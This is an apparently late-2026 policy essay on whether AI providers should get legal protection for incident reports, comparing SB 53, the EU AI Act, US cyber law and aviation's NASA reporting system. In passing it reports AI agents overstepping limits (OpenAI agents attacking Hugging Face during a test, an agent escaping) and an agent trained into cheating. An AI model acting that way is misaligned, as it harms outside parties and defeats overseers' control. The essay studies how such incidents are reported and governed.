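Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a fix made after an accident to prove negligence, so an AI provider can retrain its agent without the change being treated as an admission of negligence. Most federal courts do not extend this protection to the investigation that led to the fix, so a company takes less legal risk by correcting a fault than by writing down why it existed.

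*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* found that when companies suffer data breaches, lawyers often direct the investigation so that its findings stay confidential, and frequently tell technical investigators not to put recommendations in writing. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods based the paper on interviews with more than 60 people with experience of cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic were more open about their incidents in the summer of 2026, but that was before California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

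### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena that helps the government gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported the demands the next day. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to the summary in *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and details of privacy policies. It could use these to compare what the companies promised customers with what their staff knew.

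*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day Anthropic pitched its planned share sale to investors (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

The demands do not prove that the FTC punishes companies for disclosing incidents. The agency had confirmed its investigation several days before Anthropic disclosed the false murder tip, and it does not appear to have accused either company of a violation. But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force that told AI companies on 9 October to disclose incidents immediately. Five days later, the FTC demanded incident records from two of them. A cautious lawyer who read both documents would probably advise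 a company to report incidents promptly but in little detail.

The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations. If those organisations include outside evaluators such as METR, a provider that shares its full transcripts with an evaluator must expect that the government may read them too.

### Four kinds of protection

People who want to protect incident reports may mean any of four things:

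- Secrecy from the public: the agency does not release the report to journalists or competitors, but it can still act on it.
- A ban on use in court: nobody may use the report as evidence against the company, though a victim can still use other evidence, such as the agent's logs.
- A reduced penalty: the regulator fines the company less, or not at all, because it reported. Victims can still sue.
- Protection of the employee who reports: the company may not dismiss or punish staff for telling the authorities about a danger.

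A *safe harbour* for companies usually bans the use of their reports in court, reduces their penalties, or does both. None of the three main texts on AI incidents offers a complete one.

| Protection | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act | US federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy from the public | Yes, against public records requests | Yes, for trade secrets and other confidential information | None of its own |
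| Ban on use in court | No | No | No |
| Reduced penalty | No | Partly, because reporting can lower some fines | No penalty to reduce |
| Protection of employees | Yes, for some safety staff | Yes, for a wide range of workers | No |

California exempts incident reports from public records requests, but the reporting section of SB 53, as it appears on Counsel Stack, does not forbid the attorney general, who enforces the law, from using a report in a lawsuit. The law does excuse a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This helps a company whose first explanation turns out to be wrong, as Anthropic's did in July.

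In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep business secrets confidential. Article 99 requires national authorities to consider whether a company itself reported the breach when they set a fine, but it doesn't guarantee a specific reduction. The separate article on fines for general-purpose models doesn't mention self-reporting. New EU product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, may also make lawsuits easier because they treat software as a product and let courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence.

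The US federal guidance is voluntary, so it can't offer legal protection. It may even increase a company's legal exposure. According to Hoefer, the guidance recommends root-cause analyses and after-action reports, and a company that follows it will hold more of the documents that plaintiffs want.

### What US cybersecurity law already protects

Congress has written stronger protections for reports of cyberattacks. Under CIRCIA, the law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, nobody may use a required report, or a document created solely to prepare it, as evidence in court. The government may not base an enforcement action on information it obtained only through the report. Plaintiffs can still obtain a company's ordinary records, so an electricity company can't hide its server logs by attaching them to a report. These protections don't yet help with mandatory reports, because CIRCIA's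 rule isn't final.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share information about cyber threats. It would probably cover a description of the flaw an AI agent exploited, but not an explanation of how training had taught the agent to cheat. Its protection against lawsuits also applies only if the company shares the information in an approved way. A company may sometimes be legally allowed to share information without being protected from liability (CISA, 2024).

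Another weakness of the 2015 act is that it keeps expiring. It lapsed briefly in October 2025, and *Improving Cyber Governance in a Shifting Regulatory Environment* (Windholz, 2026) calls such a safe harbour a "fragile foundation" for a company's security strategy. A stopgap measure keeps the act in force until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A company that reports an AI incident today may be sued over it in three years, so a safe harbour should keep protecting old reports even if the law lapses.

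### Who may speak to outsiders

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

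The public doesn't have the evidence to decide between these accounts. But even if the researchers are right, SB 53 might not have protected conversations with METR. It protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or specified people inside the company, and an outside evaluator like METR is none of these. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and former staff, but it too mainly protects reports made inside the company or to an authority.

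Extending these laws to every conversation with an outsider would go too far, because a company needs to protect model weights and customers' data. A provider and its evaluator could instead agree in writing which staff may answer questions freely and which subjects need approval. Both would then know the rules before an incident gives anyone a reason to bend them.

### How aviation protects pilots who report mistakes

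On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to receive the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA still pays for the system. NASA removes details that could identify the reporter and returns a proof of filing. *What the evidence list actually defines*, by the AI company TinyFish, also describes these steps. NASA then adds many of the reports to a public database and sends alerts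 about urgent hazards.

A pilot who reports gets two benefits. The FAA may not use the report in an enforcement action. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if:

- the violation was unintentional
- the pilot filed the report within 10 days
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the violation does not raise doubts about the pilot's competence

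The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) doesn't protect people who report accidents or crimes, and NASA passes those reports on with the names still attached. The protection the FAA offers for other reports doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing.

The system has received more than two million reports, so aviation workers evidently trust it. Its effect on accidents is much harder to establish, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the decades in which flying became far safer. The reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file them and some file mainly for the legal protection.

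### Whether this would work for AI companies

ASRS would not transfer easily to AI companies that report on themselves. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of the test or the model could identify the company. The FAA's waiver is valuable to pilots because they depend on their licences, but an American AI developer needs no licence and has few federal rules to follow. A regulator's promise of leniency would therefore do little to reduce the developer's legal risk, which comes mostly from lawsuits and investigations like the FTC's.

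The condition that a violation be unintentional would also be hard to apply. Nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face, but staff decided on 27 June to let the test continue after a warning. Lawyers could argue at length about whether that counts as an unintentional violation.

Confidential reporting would work better for the people inside AI companies. Engineers, contractors and outside evaluators could report near misses to a body with no power to punish anyone, and it could combine their reports before publishing a lesson. There are enough of these people to offer some anonymity, but a manager might still guess who filed a report from who was on duty, so they would also need protection from dismissal.

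The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme for airlines is the closer precedent for a company that reports on itself. The FAA can forgo a fine if the airline reports an unintentional violation before the agency finds out, stops it immediately and agrees to a lasting fix. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, although Southwest kept flying the aircraft for another 1,451 flights. Two FAA inspectors exposed this, and Southwest later paid $7.5 million. An agency that offers AI companies leniency should check that the dangerous activity has stopped, preferably using staff who do not deal with the company every day.

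### Safe harbours and the victims

In September 2026, GovAI recommended that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting. These would supplement mandatory reporting and independent investigations. An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith.

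A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how much more AI companies would report if they had legal protection. A rise in reports would be weak evidence that the protection worked, since agents might only be misbehaving more often. An auditor could instead search a random sample of a provider's logs for near misses, before and during the pilot, and check what share the provider had reported. With so few companies the result would still be uncertain, but it would be better evidence than a count of reports.

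The main objection to immunity is that it makes victims pay for a reporting system that makes everyone else safer. If the provider in the freight case owed nothing because it had reported promptly, the warehouse firm and the clinic would bear the cost of its mistake, and the provider would have less reason to prevent another. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, treats liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for a framework's other obligations.

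This argument is convincing against immunity for the incident itself, but weaker against a rule that only keeps the report out of court. The warehouse firm could still sue and demand the agent's logs and the engineer's March email, because neither was created for the report. But it would lose the provider's explanation of how those records fit together, and a small firm might be unable to pay an expert to work this out. The law could reduce that disadvantage by requiring the provider to give victims a factual account of what its agent did to them.

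### What each design gives up

Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie cyber reporting to the public purposes it serves. This approach also helps with AI reporting, because each way of protecting reports sacrifices a different purpose.

Candid reporting is safer when one body learns from incidents and another enforces the rules, as with ASRS. However, the enforcer may then never hear about a company that keeps making the same dangerous mistake. The learning body could pass on evidence of crimes or imminent danger, but every exception gives companies another reason to withhold information.

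An agency might wait 90 days before publishing how an agent escaped, so that every provider has time to fix the same flaw before attackers learn of it. During those days, outsiders can't check the provider's explanation, and customers may keep using a product they would have avoided. The agency should therefore privately warn the other providers and the known victims immediately. It must also secure its files, since a collection of working attack methods is an obvious target and government systems can be breached, as CISA's were in early 2024.

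Publishing lessons from incidents without naming the company spares it embarrassment, but leaves customers such as hospitals and banks unaware of which supplier was careless. An agency could make a lesson harder to trace to one company by waiting until several have reported similar failures and describing them together, but this would delay the lesson.

Penalties for silence work only if they are large enough to offset the chance that the provider won't be caught. Suppose an incident would cost a provider $50 million in damages if the victims could prove what happened, and there is a 20% chance that they will find out without a report. Silence costs the provider $10 million on average, before any fine. If a report made the victims certain to win, the fine for silence would have to exceed $200 million to make reporting cheaper, because the provider would pay it only one time in five. If keeping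 the report out of court cut the victims' chance of winning to 40%, a fine just above $50 million would be enough. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, while the EU's maximum for a large developer of general-purpose models could exceed $200 million.

Large fines can make a company report on time, but a company that fears liability will have its lawyers remove anything useful from the report. It would be better to split the report in two. The provider would have to send a short factual notice by a fixed deadline or pay a heavy fine, and the notice could be used against it in court. It would send an analysis of the causes later, and nobody could use that document against it. Victims would lose some useful evidence of negligence, and courts would have to decide which documents the provider had really written for the analysis.
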